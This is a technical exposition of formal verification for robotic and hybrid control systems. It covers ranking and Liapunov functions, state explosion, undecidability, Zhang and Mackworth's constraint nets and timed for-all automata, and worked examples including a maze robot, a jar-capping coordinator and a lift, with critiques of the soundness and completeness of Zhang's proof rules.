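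Pairs of natural numbers are also well-founded if they are compared by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. Such pairs can rank the states of the delivery robot whose distance to the next door jumps up after each delivery. The first number is the number of deliveries left, and the second is the distance to the next door in whole metres. When the robot reaches a door, the first number drops, so the rank falls even though the second number rises. For simple loops, linear programming can find some ranks of this kind automatically, and *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* reviews the methods.

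### The two definitions side by side

| | Liapunov function V | Ranking function r |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | a differential equation, or a continuous rule for each step | a transition system |
| Values | non-negative real numbers | a well-founded set, such as the natural numbers |
| At the goal | V = 0, and V > 0 elsewhere nearby | no condition |
| Away from the goal | V falls along every trace | r falls on every step |
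| Continuity | required | not required |
| Conclusion | traces that start nearby stay nearby and converge to the goal | every trace reaches the goal after finitely many steps |

The rows on values and continuity show why the conclusions differ. Liapunov's theorem needs continuity to stop V from levelling off above zero. The values of a ranking function cannot descend for ever, so it works without continuity, even for a heater that is either on or off.

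One can often turn a Liapunov function into a ranking function. If a Liapunov function V drops by at least some fixed γ > 0 on every step taken outside a target region, then V/γ, rounded down to a whole number, falls by at least 1 on each of those steps. This rounded value is therefore a ranking function for reaching the region, and its starting value limits the number of steps needed to get there. There may be no such γ when the target is a single point. For example, the weight on the spring never comes completely to rest under its exact equations.

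The converse theorems for Liapunov functions are control theory's counterpart to Vardi's theorem. Vardi thought that researchers should look for ranks with properties useful in verification, rather than make proving the existence of ranks their main goal, since every correct program has them.

### State explosion

A search is practical only when there are few enough states to visit, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten rooms, each with a ten-state thermostat, have ten billion joint states. Clarke and colleagues explain that, in general, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states.

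Some of these combinations never occur. In *Modeling and Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Ábrahám and Schupp (2017) join two pedestrian lights at a crossing so that one turns green exactly when the other turns red, and the system can reach only two of the four combinations of colours. But the number of reachable states can still grow fast. Merz checked a simple model of a lift with the model checker SPIN. Checking the safety properties meant exploring 6,151 states with four floors, 35,721 with five and 194,556 with six. Proving that the lift eventually answers every call to the first floor, provided it does not stand idle for ever, took 1.1 seconds with four floors and 77 seconds with six.

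The length of the specification also matters in theory, since the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. In practice, specifications tend to be short, and the size of the system is the bottleneck.

Several techniques help with state explosion. If two processes take steps that do not affect each other, a checker can often explore one order of the steps and skip the other. If a system contains identical parts, the checker can treat states that differ only by swapping those parts as one. It can also save memory by storing a short code for each visited state instead of the state itself. Two states may then share a code, so the search may skip one of them and miss a fault, but any error it reports is still genuine. Other tools use decision diagrams or logic solvers to handle whole sets of states at once. None of these techniques works on every system. Clarke and colleagues point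 out that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, on the standard assumption that some problems solvable with modest memory cannot be solved in modest time.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

With infinitely many states, the obstacle is more fundamental because no algorithm can model check every system correctly. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A program with unbounded whole-number variables is a transition system, and "the program eventually halts" has the form ◇p, so a model checker that always gave the right answer for such systems would solve the halting problem. A procedure that always either found a ranking function or reported that there was none would also solve it, because every program that halts has a ranking function.

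One can still prove that a particular program halts. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, suggest changing the task slightly so that a tool must never give a wrong answer but may answer "unknown". The interesting question is then how often the tool has to answer "unknown".

Verifying physical systems can be undecidable even when their quantities stay within bounds. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) starts from timed automata, which are finite diagrams with clocks that all run at the same speed and that the system can test and reset. An algorithm can decide which states a timed automaton can reach. The paper shows that no algorithm can do this for every system that also has a single stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause.

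Their proofs use clocks to simulate a machine with two whole-number counters, storing each counter's value as a clock reading. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts. In the version with a variable that runs at speed 2 or speed 1, a counter at 0, 1, 2 or 3 corresponds to a reading of 2, 1, ½ or ¼. Adding 1 to the counter halves the reading, and subtracting 1 doubles it. The reading can always be halved again, so the counter can grow without limit while the clock stays within a fixed interval. Bounding the variables therefore does not make the problem decidable as long as the model treats them as exact real numbers.

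Henzinger and colleagues also showed that reachability stays decidable for systems whose variables change at rates within fixed ranges, if the system never compares variables that change at different rates and resets a variable whenever its range of rates changes. Even the thermostat with constant heating and cooling breaks the second rule, since the room keeps its temperature when the furnace switches. No algorithm decides reachability for every system in the wider class without these rules, but it may still be possible to verify particular systems. Decidability also depends on the number of variables. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems that move in a fixed direction at a fixed speed within each of finitely many regions. They found a decision procedure for two dimensions and proved that none exists for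 three or more.

Some of these questions become decidable when the number of steps is limited. Ábrahám and Schupp note that, for hybrid systems whose quantities change at constant rates, an algorithm can still decide whether a given state is reachable within a fixed number of steps. For example, it could establish that a heating system stays below 25 degrees through its first hundred switchings, but that result would not cover later switchings.

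## For-all automata as specifications of an agent's behaviour

Zhang and Mackworth's constraint nets describe a thermostat's switch and the cooling room in one notation, and their timed for-all automata specify how the combined system should behave. Zhang (1994) develops both formalisms in full in *A Foundation for the Design and Analysis of Robotic Systems and Behaviors*.

### Constraint nets

A constraint net consists of locations and transductions. A location is like a wire or a variable, and has a value at each moment. A transduction turns the histories of some locations into the history of another, and it must be causal, like P, C and E in the equations for the closed loop. At most one transduction feeds each location, so a net is a list of equations with one location on each left-hand side. The ten-state thermostat needs four, where T is the temperature, h is the heater setting, and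 T⁺ and h⁺ are their next values:

- h⁺ = switch(T, h)
- T⁺ = T + 1 if h⁺ is on, T − 1 if h⁺ is off
- h = delay(on)(h⁺)
- T = delay(20)(T⁺)

Here "switch" is that thermostat's switching rule. A delay outputs its starting value at the first step and its input from one step earlier at every later step. Replacing h⁺ with h in the second equation gives the late thermostat.

The behaviour of a net is the least fixed point of its equations, and we can compute it in rounds. At first every location is undefined at every moment. Applying the equations once gives h = on and T = 20 at moment 0, because the delays need no input there. The next three rounds give, in turn, h⁺ = on at moment 0, T⁺ = 21 at moment 0, and T = 21 at moment 1. Each round adds values without changing earlier ones, and together the rounds produce the familiar cycle. The solution is "least" because any other solution agrees with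 every value found this way.

This construction can leave a location undefined even when the equation has an ordinary solution. For example, x = 0.5x + 2 has the solution 4, but in a net, x would have to be known before it could be computed, so it stays undefined. Adding a delay with starting value 0 to the loop gives the sequence 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, ..., which converges to 4. The distance |x − 4| halves at each step, so it is a Liapunov function for the net with the delay.

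Time in a net can be any linearly ordered set with suitable measures of distance and duration, and values can be numbers, symbols or truth values. Some transductions take a clock as an extra input, act only when it signals an event, and hold their output until the next event. A single net can therefore describe the kind of system Zhang and Mackworth (1995) had in mind in *Constraint Nets*, such as a robot with a digital controller and a physical body.

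For differential equations, Zhang defines an integrator as the limit of a net with ever shorter delays. For x' = −x, this gives the usual exponential decay. The equation x' = 2√x with x(0) = 0 has infinitely many solutions, including x = 0 and x = t², and the net gives x = 0. For x' = 1/(2x) with x(0) = 0, the net's value is undefined after the start, although x = √t is a solution in the ordinary sense. An engineer therefore has to check that the net's solution is the intended one.

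### Automata that must accept every run

Manna and Pnueli (1987), in *Specification and verification of concurrent programs by ∀-automata*, introduced the for-all automaton as a way of specifying programs. It has five parts, (Q, R, S, e, c):

- Q is a finite set of automaton states.
- R is the set of recurrent states and S the set of stable states. States in neither set are bad.
- e(q) is the entry condition, which the system's first state must satisfy if the automaton is to start in q.
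- c(q, q′) is the transition condition, which the system's current state must satisfy if the automaton is to move from q to q′.

In discrete time, a run over a trace v assigns an automaton state r(t) to every moment t. The system's state v(0) must satisfy e(r(0)), and each later v(t) must satisfy c(r(t−1), r(t)). A run is accepting if it visits some recurrent state infinitely often, or if from some moment on it visits only stable states. The automaton accepts the trace only if all its runs over that trace are accepting.

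Several conditions can hold at once, so one trace may have many runs. A for-all automaton accepts a trace only if all its runs are accepting, whereas an ordinary nondeterministic automaton requires only one. Choices in a for-all automaton therefore work like "and" instead of "or". Suppose a delivery robot must never touch a wall and must also reach its door. A designer can draw one automaton for each requirement and treat the two as a single automaton with two possible starting states. Every trace then has a run in each half, and both runs must be accepting. If one accepting run were enough, a robot that touched a wall but reached its door would also be accepted.

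Requiring every run to be accepting also makes proofs easier. If one accepting run were enough, a proof would have to identify that run for each trace, and the right choice at one moment might depend on what the system did later. With a for-all automaton, the proof can pair system states with automaton states and show that every path through the pairs meets the acceptance condition. Vardi reduced correctness to termination in a similar way, and the proof rules for agents also work on such pairs.

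Computer scientists now call automata of this kind universal. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) defines universal co-Büchi automata, in which every path must visit the marked states only finitely often. A for-all automaton without recurrent states is a universal co-Büchi automaton whose marked states are the bad states.

Because a trace is accepted when all its runs are accepting, a trace with no runs would pass automatically. Zhang therefore requires automata to be complete, meaning that some entry condition always holds and some transition is always possible. A designer can complete any automaton by adding a bad error state that catches every missing case and has no way out. In continuous time, even a complete automaton has no run over a trace that forces infinitely many changes of automaton state within a finite interval, so a proof must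 also rule out such traces.

### Goals, safety and deadlines

Let G be the condition that a robot is within some distance of its target. The automaton for reaching the goal and staying there has a bad state, "outside", and a stable state, "inside". It can start in either state and is "inside" exactly when G holds. A run is accepting if it visits "outside" only finitely often in discrete time, or eventually leaves it for good in continuous time, so the automaton expresses ◇□G. Zhang calls this property reachability, which elsewhere usually means getting to the goal once.

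If "inside" is recurrent instead of stable, the same diagram expresses □◇G. The thermostat with wide thresholds alternates between the two states forever, so it fails the first specification and meets the second.

A safety specification needs only one stable state, labelled with the safe condition. If the condition ever fails, the automaton enters the error state and stays there. Zhang warns that undefined values can make such a specification too easy to satisfy. If the danger is x > 100 and the label is "not x > 100", a model in which x is undefined passes as safe. The label x < 100 avoids this, because it is false when x is undefined.

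The automaton specifying that every request E gets a response F has a recurrent state, "idle", and a bad state, "waiting". A request moves it to "waiting" and a response moves it back. "Idle" has to be recurrent because requests may keep coming for ever, and then no run settles in one state. Mackworth and Zhang call this property bounded response, but the automaton sets no common bound on response times. An agent that takes one minute to respond to its first request, two to its second, three to its third, and so on, satisfies it.

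Zhang and Mackworth added time bounds so that the automata can express deadlines. A local bound τ(q) limits the length of each uninterrupted stay in the timed state q. With τ(waiting) = 5, the last automaton specifies a response within 5 time units.

The second kind of bound, τ(bad), is global. It limits the total time in bad states over any stretch in which the run visits no recurrent state. For example, a lift might have to answer a call within 60 seconds, not counting time when passengers hold its doors open. The automaton can have a recurrent state for "no call waiting", a bad state for "call waiting, doors free" and a stable state for "call waiting, doors held". With τ(bad) = 60, time counts only while a call is waiting and the doors are free, and the count resets after the lift has answered.

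A local bound applies to each stay in a state separately. Mackworth and Zhang use the "outside" and "inside" diagram for a learning algorithm whose error must fall below a tolerance, and put a local bound t on "outside" so that learning finishes within time t. The error could still rise above the tolerance several times after the first success, as long as each rise lasted no longer than t. A global bound of t would limit the total time the error spends above the tolerance.

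Automata can also be more compact than formulas. In 1992 Zhang and Mackworth considered a robot that holds a jar with one hand and caps it with the other. Their temporal formula has three clauses: the first jar comes before the first cap, a cap comes between any two jars, and a jar comes between any two caps. An automaton needs only two stable states, "jar next" and "cap next", and the error state for any action out of turn.

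### What the automata can and cannot express

In discrete time, for-all automata can express exactly the same properties as Büchi automata. They can express more than the temporal logic built from "next" and "until", in which □ and ◇ are definable. For example, no formula of that logic expresses that p holds at least in every other state (Wolper, Vardi and Sistla, *Reasoning about infinite computation paths*, 1983). An automaton that alternates between two stable states at every step, and checks p in only one of them, does express this property. The obvious formula, "p holds now, and whenever p holds, it holds again two steps later", is too strong, because if p happens to hold at moment 1, it must also hold at moments 3, 5 and so on.

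In dense time, where there is always another moment between any two, this automaton no longer works because there is no next step. A run has to remain in one state for a short interval after each moment. Zhang concludes that the automata lose the ability to count and are no more expressive than temporal logic. They can no longer count time steps, but the general claim is too strong. An automaton with four states can record whether a signal is on and whether it has switched on an even or odd number of times. It changes state only when the signal changes, so it also works in dense time, and temporal logic without extra operators cannot express this kind of parity.

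Zhang also compares timed for-all automata with timed Büchi automata, which measure time with clocks that they can reset but not pause. Such clocks can enforce a local bound, but a global bound needs a stopwatch that pauses in stable states, so timed Büchi automata cannot express it in general. They can, however, express some timed properties that timed for-all automata cannot. The negation of a timed for-all specification may not be expressible as a timed for-all automaton.

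An automaton with the condition |x| < ε covers only one value of ε, so it can only approximate convergence to a point. This approximation is often all an engineer needs.

Neither for-all automata nor their timed version can specify that an agent uses the least possible energy over time. Whether a trace meets this requirement depends on how much energy other possible traces would have used, but the automaton accepts or rejects each trace on its own. A fixed energy limit is easier to specify, because the model can include a location that adds up the energy used, and a safety automaton can then check that the total stays below the limit.

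For-all automata also lack probabilities. Zhang and Mackworth, in *Formal Specification of Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, suggest replacing "all runs" with "x% runs". As it stands, this confuses variation among the runs over a single trace with variation among traces. The runs over a single trace come from choices in the specification, which have no assigned probabilities. A requirement that the robot succeed 99% of the time needs a probability distribution over traces, which probabilistic constraint nets can supply.

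### Agents that solve constraints

Nets and automata can describe agents of any design, but Mackworth and Zhang favour a constraint-based design. A constraint is a relation between the states of the controller, the body and the environment, such as "the room is at the target temperature". Mackworth and Zhang require only recurrence, so the matching automaton has "inside" as its recurrent state.

Constraint-solving programs usually receive a fixed problem and return an answer. A robot chasing a ball has a problem that changes while the robot is solving it, partly because of the robot's own movements. Mackworth and Zhang therefore treat solving as a process in time, like the net that approaches 4. The designer can do the proofs beforehand, so the controller doesn't need to reason about logic while it runs.

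In a larger agent, the controller has several layers. Each layer sends constraints to the layer below and reports to the layer above. For example, a soccer robot's upper layer might decide to intercept the ball, and a lower layer might turn this into wheel speeds. The lower layers typically work in continuous time, and the upper ones respond to events. Everything below a layer acts as a simpler body that the layer can command. Mackworth and Zhang report that a designer can sometimes generate a correct controller automatically from the constraint and a model of the body and environment, and they cite a simple goal-scoring robot as an example.

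### One language or two

Zhang uses one language for models and another for specifications mainly because a net describes how parts fit together, each reacting to its own inputs, whereas a specification constrains the behaviour of the whole. The model must also be executable, since the net for a controller can serve as the controller itself, but a specification such as "eventually the robot stays near its target" cannot be executed.

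Keeping the specification language weak also makes verification more practical. Constraint nets can compute anything a computer can, so no algorithm can check all of them. But if time is discrete and the system has finitely many states, Zhang's procedure checks a net against a timed for-all automaton in time polynomial in the size of both.

Leslie Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions, by contrast, describes systems and their properties in the same logic. The claims that a system meets its specification and that one system implements another are therefore both logical implications. A designer can start with an abstract description and refine it step by step, using each description as the specification for the next.

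A single language for models and specifications would make layered controllers easier to verify. The specification of a lower layer describes the simpler body that the layer above relies on, so the designer could use it directly as a model when verifying the upper layer. With separate languages, the designer has to describe the same behaviour again as a net, and then show that the net allows everything the lower layer might do.

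## The generalised Liapunov rules for checking an agent

Verifying an agent requires showing that the for-all automaton specifying its behaviour accepts every trace of the constraint net describing it. For concurrent programs, Manna and Pnueli's *Specification and verification of concurrent programs by ∀-automata* presents a single sound and complete proof rule, which requires a condition and a rank for each automaton state. Zhang and Mackworth adapted the rule to constraint nets in 1992. In her 1994 thesis Zhang replaced the ranks with real-valued Liapunov functions, gave separate functions for the local and global time bounds, and extended the method to continuous time.

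The rules apply to pairs (q, s), where q is the automaton's state and s is the system's. A pair (q, s) can move to (q′, s′) if the system can step from s to s′ and s′ satisfies the transition condition c(q, q′).

### The three rules in discrete time

For each automaton state q, the designer has to find an invariant α(q), a condition that the system satisfies whenever the automaton is in q. This takes two checks:

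- If s is an initial state of the system and satisfies the entry condition e(q), then s satisfies α(q).
- If s satisfies α(q) and (q, s) can move to (q′, s′), then s′ satisfies α(q′).

Apart from replacing programs with transition systems, Zhang left this part of Manna and Pnueli's rule as it was.

The designer also needs a Liapunov function for each automaton state. Its value ρ(q, s) must be a non-negative real number for every s that satisfies α(q). There must also be one fixed ε > 0 such that, whenever s satisfies α(q) and (q, s) can move to (q′, s′),

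- ρ(q′, s′) ≤ ρ(q, s) if q is stable,
- ρ(q′, s′) ≤ ρ(q, s) − ε if q is bad.

The rules put no condition on steps out of recurrent states, so the value may rise by any amount on those steps. Manna and Pnueli took the values from a well-founded set, where any drop is enough. The non-negative real numbers are not well-founded, so Zhang needed the fixed ε. She also changed which steps must lower the value, from every step into a bad state in the 1992 version to every step out of one in the thesis.

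Timing functions handle deadlines, which Manna and Pnueli's automata do not have. Let m(s) be the time the system spends in s before its next step. For a state q with a local bound τ(q), the designer finds a function λ(q, s) that lies between m(s) and τ(q) and falls by at least m(s) on every step that stays in q. For the global bound τ(bad), the designer finds non-negative functions γ(q, s) that follow the same pattern as ρ, except that the drop on leaving a bad state is at least m(s) instead of ε. In addition, γ must be at most τ(bad) whenever q is bad.

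### Why the rules are sound

For any trace of the system and any run of the automaton over it, the trace's first state satisfies the invariant of the run's first automaton state, and each step preserves this. By induction, the invariants hold at every moment, so every later value of ρ is defined.

If the run visits some recurrent state infinitely often, it is accepting. Otherwise there is a moment after which it visits only stable and bad states. Let w be the value of ρ at that moment. From then on ρ never rises, and it falls by at least ε every time the run leaves a bad state. Since ρ cannot go below zero, the run can visit bad states at most w/ε more times. After the last visit the run stays in stable states, so it is also accepting.

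If an uninterrupted stay in q passes through the system states s₁, …, sₙ, the function λ starts at τ(q) or less, decreases by at least m(s₁) + … + m(sₙ₋₁) by the time the system reaches sₙ, and is still at least m(sₙ) there. The stay therefore lasts at most τ(q), so it meets the local deadline. Summing in the same way over the bad states between two visits to recurrent states gives the global bound.

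The argument covers every run over every trace without listing any of them.

### The rules in continuous time

A system in continuous time has no next step, so Zhang split each condition in two. The first part specifies what must hold at a moment, given what held just before it, and the second specifies what must hold just after a moment, given what held at it. She then replaced ordinary induction with a form of continuous induction from a book by G. F. Khilmi on the many-body problem. Suppose a property holds at time 0, holds at any moment if it held at all earlier ones, and, whenever it holds at a moment, continues to hold for at least a short time. Then it holds forever. Otherwise, there would be a latest moment up to which it had always held. The second assumption implies that it also holds at that moment, and the third that it holds for a short time afterwards, so that moment could not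 be the latest.

The conditions on ρ become conditions on its rate of change. The value of ρ must not rise while the automaton is in a stable state, and must fall by at least ε per unit of time while it is in a bad state.

For example, suppose a system follows the equation x′ = −x from any starting point in |x| ≤ 1, and the goal is |x| < 0.1. The automaton has a bad state "outside", where |x| ≥ 0.1, and a stable state "inside". The condition |x| ≤ 1 can serve as the invariant for both, since it holds at the start and |x| never grows. The Liapunov function can be |x|, which falls at the rate |x|. Outside the goal this rate is at least 0.1, so ε = 0.1. Since |x| is at most 1 at the start, the system spends at most 1/0.1 = 10 units of time outside.

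The true limit is much lower. Let the function be ln(|x|/0.1) outside the goal and 0 inside it. Outside, its derivative is x′/x = −1, so it falls by one per unit of time and is itself a global timing function. By the invariant, it is never more than ln 10, or about 2.30. A trace that starts at |x| = 1 takes exactly that long to reach the edge of the goal, so no smaller bound is correct. The function x², which an engineer might try first, gives a bound of 50.

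The invariant |x| ≤ 1 is needed only for the deadline. Without it, |x| still falls at a rate of at least 0.1 outside the goal, so every trace reaches the goal and stays there. But a trace that starts at 1,000 takes about 9.2 units of time, and one that starts further out takes longer, so no single value of τ(bad) works for all traces.

*Specification and verification of hybrid dynamic systems with Timed ∀-automata* (Zhang and Mackworth, 1996) describes the method as a generalisation of stability analysis. Sublevel sets make this precise. Suppose V satisfies the conditions of Liapunov's theorem for asymptotic stability on a closed, bounded sublevel set V ≤ r, and let the goal be V < c for some positive c below r. Where c ≤ V ≤ r, the derivative V′ is continuous and negative, so it has a largest value, −ε. V is therefore a Liapunov function in Zhang's sense, with V ≤ r as the invariant, and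 the system reaches the goal within time r/ε. The classical theorem corresponds to having such a proof for every c.

The rules also allow functions that would not meet the conditions of any stability theorem. The function ρ does not have to be zero at the goal, and it can jump when the automaton changes state.

### A lamp that passes the test and fails the specification

The continuous rules can be unsound even if time never ends and every trace has a run, conditions that Zhang states are sufficient. Suppose a lamp flashes once in every second, first for half a second, then for a quarter, then for an eighth, and so on. The specification is that the lamp eventually stays off, so "on" is bad and "off" is stable. Let ρ be the total on-time remaining, which is 1 at the start. It falls at rate 1 while the lamp is on and stays constant while the lamp is off, so it satisfies the rules with ε = 1.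 The trace has a run because the lamp changes only twice a second, but the specification fails because the lamp never stays off for good.

Zhang correctly proves that the total time in bad states is finite, and then concludes that a run which stops visiting recurrent states must end up in stable ones. This follows in discrete time, where each visit to a bad state takes at least ε, but not in continuous time, where infinitely many ever shorter visits can fit into a finite total.

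The proof works if we also assume that each visit to a bad state lasts at least some fixed time, as it would if the relevant quantities changed only at the ticks of a digital clock. It also works if we assume instead that the system cannot leave its goal after reaching it. The example x′ = −x and the sublevel sets above both meet this second condition, so their proofs are still valid.

### The maze traveller

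A robot that has to get round obstacles is a harder case for a Liapunov function, because it often has to move away from where it wants to go. Zhang and Mackworth consider a robot that crosses a maze from west to east. The maze consists of separate T-shaped obstacles of limited size, each turned in one of four directions, on an unbounded grid. The controller uses an east sensor, a north sensor and one bit of memory:

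- If the east is clear, the robot moves east.
- If the east is blocked and the memory is on, it moves south.
- If the east is blocked and the memory is off, it moves north, or waits for a step if the north is blocked too.

The memory turns on one step after the north sensor detects a wall. It turns off after a step in which both the north and the east are clear.

The specification is that the robot moves east infinitely often. Since it never moves west, this takes it past the end of any finite maze. The automaton has a recurrent state, "moving east", and a bad state, "blocked". Each state's own label serves as its invariant, so all the work lies in the rank. Zhang and Mackworth use pairs of numbers, in which the second number matters only when the first ones are equal. If L is the greatest length of an obstacle, the rank is

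- (1, L + 1) when the robot is moving east,
- (1, distance to the obstacle's north end) when it is blocked with the memory off,
- (0, distance to the obstacle's south end) when it is blocked with the memory on.

Let L = 4, and let an upright T occupy rows 0 to 4, with its bar in row 4 and its stem below. The robot comes in along row 0, under the bar, and hits the foot of the stem.

| Step | Row | East blocked | North blocked | Memory | Move | Rank |
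|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | off | east | (1, 5) |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | off | north | (1, 4) |
| 2 | 1 | yes | no | off | north | (1, 3) |
| 3 | 2 | yes | no | off | north | (1, 2) |
| 4 | 3 | yes | yes | off | wait | (1, 1) |
| 5 | 3 | yes | yes | on | south | (0, 3) |
| 6 | 2 | yes | no | on | south | (0, 2) |
| 7 | 1 | yes | no | on | south | (0, 1) |
| 8 | 0 | yes | no | on | south | (0, 0) |
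| 9 | −1 | no | no | on | east | (1, 5) |

The rank falls on every step into "blocked", as the 1992 rule requires. It returns to (1, 5) when the robot gets clear, which the rule allows because "moving east" is recurrent. At step 8 the robot is back where it was at step 1, so a function of its position alone could not have kept falling between those steps. The rank can because it also depends on the controller's memory, which is also why it drops from step 4 to step 5, when the robot does not move.

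The same proof needs only whole numbers in the form of the rule that Zhang used in 1994. "Moving east" has the value 0, and the ten possible ranks of a blocked robot are numbered from 1 for (0, 0) to 10 for (1, 4). The values in the table become 0, 10, 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and ε is 1.

Because there are ten possible ranks, the robot can never be blocked for more than ten steps in a row. Zhang and Mackworth specify a deadline of 2L steps, which is 8 here, and this robot only just meets it.

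The proof depends on the shape of the obstacles. The controller does not need a south sensor, because a robot blocked to the north and east by a separate T can always get out to the south. An obstacle shaped like a square bracket, with arms pointing west at both ends, would trap the robot. It would push against the lower arm for ever, and the distance to the south end would stop falling. Zhang and Mackworth's equations would not reveal this, because in them every move south succeeds, even when something is in the way.

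### A proof that needs only invariants

The jar-capping robot has a simpler proof. Its hands work at their own speeds, and a coordinator makes them take turns. Each signal is a bit, and a change in the bit, in either direction, counts as an event. A change in C₁ tells the left hand to pick up a jar, and a change in C₂ tells the right hand to fit a cap. The hands make their requests through R₁ and R₂. The coordinator consists of two small circuits, whose next outputs are

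C₁⁺ = R₁ if R₁ ≠ C₂, otherwise C₁
C₂⁺ = C₁ if C₁ ≠ R₂, otherwise C₂

Both outputs start at 0. The invariants for the automaton's states are C₁ = C₂ for "jar next", C₁ ≠ C₂ for "cap next" and "false" for the error state.

In "jar next" the outputs are equal, so C₂⁺ equals C₂ in either case of its equation, and no cap can come. If C₁ changes, the outputs then differ and the automaton moves to "cap next". In "cap next" the outputs differ. Since a bit has only two values, R₁ ≠ C₂ then means R₁ = C₁, so C₁ cannot change and no jar can come. If C₂ changes, it takes the value of C₁, and the automaton moves back to "jar next" with the outputs equal. No step leads to the error state, so "false" is a correct invariant for that state.

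The Liapunov functions here can all be the constant 0, which satisfies every condition because no trace ever reaches a bad state. The same is true of any safety specification whose only bad state is the error state. The proof holds for every sequence of requests, however slow either hand is. Like other safety proofs, it does not show that the robot ever caps a jar.

### Whether suitable functions always exist

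Zhang also claims the converse for discrete time: if a system meets its specification, there are invariants, Liapunov functions and timing functions that prove it. She defines α(q) to be true of s exactly when the system and automaton can reach the pair (q, s). She sets ρ to 0 in recurrent states. Everywhere else, ρ(q, s) is the largest number of bad states on any path that starts at (q, s) and avoids recurrent states. This extends the count of bad states used as the rank for the ten-state thermostat.

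The largest number may not exist. Suppose a system picks any whole number n on its first step, spends n steps in bad states, and then stays at its goal for ever. Every trace meets the specification. But the Liapunov function loses at least ε on each bad step, so its value at the start must be at least nε for every n, and no real number is that large. The claim of completeness is therefore false as it stands. Allowing infinite values would not help, because subtracting ε from infinity leaves infinity, and the rules would then accept a system that stayed in bad states for ever.

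Manna and Pnueli's well-founded sets easily handle this case, because the starting state can have rank ω, as in the machine that waits for a number. So the change to real numbers made the continuous version possible but weakened the method somewhat in discrete time.

The rules are complete again if the system has finitely many states, because the number of bad states is then finite by the same argument as for the thermostat. They are also complete if the specification sets a finite global deadline and every step takes at least some fixed time. A system that meets the deadline can then take only a bounded number of bad steps between visits to recurrent states.

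Having finitely many successors for each state is enough for specifications without stable states, but not in general. For example, suppose a robot rests at its goal and counts the steps. It may leave after any number n of steps, and it then stays away for n steps before returning for good. No state has more than two successors, and every trace meets the specification that the robot eventually stays at its goal. But resting is a stable state, where ρ may not rise, so the value of ρ at the start must again be at least nε for every n.

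For continuous time, Zhang adds two technical conditions, one of which concerns the exact moment a run leaves a recurrent state. Her construction for this case uses the longest possible time a run spends in bad states, instead of the largest number of bad states it visits, and it fails in the same way when there is no longest time. For x′ = −x the longest time exists and is ln(|x|/0.1), the function that gave the exact deadline.

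### How much of the work a computer can do

How much the method helps depends on the kind of system. Zhang writes that it "has no practical use yet" for hybrid systems, and that she aimed to understand the concept of verifying their behaviour. The continuous conditions refer to all traces of the system, so checking them directly would require knowing those traces. In the example x′ = −x, the chain rule turns the condition into an inequality about single states, but the thesis has no general procedure for doing this. Zhang hoped to find one for particular classes of systems and properties.

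In discrete time the method is semi-automatic. The designer supplies the invariants and functions, and a program writes the conditions as formulas. Each formula has the form "if α(q) holds now and the net's equations link this moment to the next, then the required condition holds at the next moment". A theorem prover can work on such formulas without listing the system's states, so the system can have infinitely many states. The prover may still fail, because no procedure can decide the truth of every formula about, say, whole numbers.

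If the system has finitely many states, a program can do everything, including finding the invariants and functions:

1. Start from the initial pairs and keep adding every pair that the system and automaton can move to, until there are no new ones. The pairs found are the invariants.
2. Remove the pairs with recurrent states and look for a loop that contains a bad pair. If there is one, the system fails the specification.
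3. If there is a global deadline, find the path through the remaining pairs that spends the longest time in bad ones, and compare that time with the deadline.
4. For each state with a local deadline, find the longest uninterrupted stay.

The time needed is polynomial in the number of pairs, which is exponential in the number of locations in the net. But many of these locations are redundant. The program only has to keep track of the inputs and the outputs of the delays, because these determine everything else.

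The third step also needs care to stay within the polynomial bound. Zhang's pseudocode goes through "all path[s]" from each bad pair, and even a graph without loops can have exponentially many paths. The second step guarantees that any remaining loops contain only stable pairs, so a faster program can merge each loop into a single point and compute the longest path in the resulting loop-free graph, visiting each connection once.

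### A lift in a building with four floors

Zhang and Mackworth, in *Design and Analysis of Embedded Real-Time Systems*, tested the method on a lift. The plant is the lift, the environment is the passengers and their buttons, and the controller decides what the lift does next. In each unit of time in the discrete model, the lift goes up one floor, goes down one floor, serves a floor or does nothing. Serving a floor includes stopping, opening the doors and closing them. The controller keeps the lift going in one direction until there are no more requests that way. It stops at a floor if someone inside wants to get out there or someone outside wants to go in the same direction as the lift.

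Zhang and Mackworth checked two properties for four floors:

- The lift serves a passenger inside who presses the button for the second floor within 7 units of time.
- It serves a passenger on the second floor who wants to go up within 11 units.

Both properties hold, and one can find the numbers by hand. The worst moment to press the button for the second floor is just as the lift leaves that floor on its way up. If other passengers make it stop wherever it can, it serves the third floor, the fourth and the third again before returning to the second. That is four moves and three stops, or 7 units. A passenger on the second floor who wants to go up must also wait while the lift stops there on its way down, serves the first floor and comes back up. This adds two moves and two stops, for a total of 11 units. Neither deadline can therefore be shorter.

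The checker is a short Prolog program that reports success with "yes". This early version could not find invariants for itself, so Zhang and Mackworth supplied them. The algorithm in Zhang's thesis later removed that need. They also wrote a smaller model by hand in Prolog for the program to check in place of the constraint net. This model keeps only the button under test and lets the lift stop at any floor it comes to, since other passengers might have called it. This is a sensible simplification because it allows for every pattern of stops. But the "yes" applies to the smaller model, and Zhang and Mackworth relied on their own judgement in deriving that model from the net.

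The result also depends on how the model handles the buttons. In the first study, once the lift has served a floor, clearing the request takes priority over a new press of the button, so nobody can hold the lift for more than one unit. In the thesis a new press takes priority, so a passenger who keeps pressing can hold the lift at a floor for ever. Both properties then fail unless the model forbids a new request immediately after the lift has served the same one. Zhang therefore added a third specification that counts only the time the lift spends moving. Serving another floor is a stable state, moving is a bad one, and τ(bad) is 4, which is the number of moves in the worst case above. The checker confirmed this property as well.

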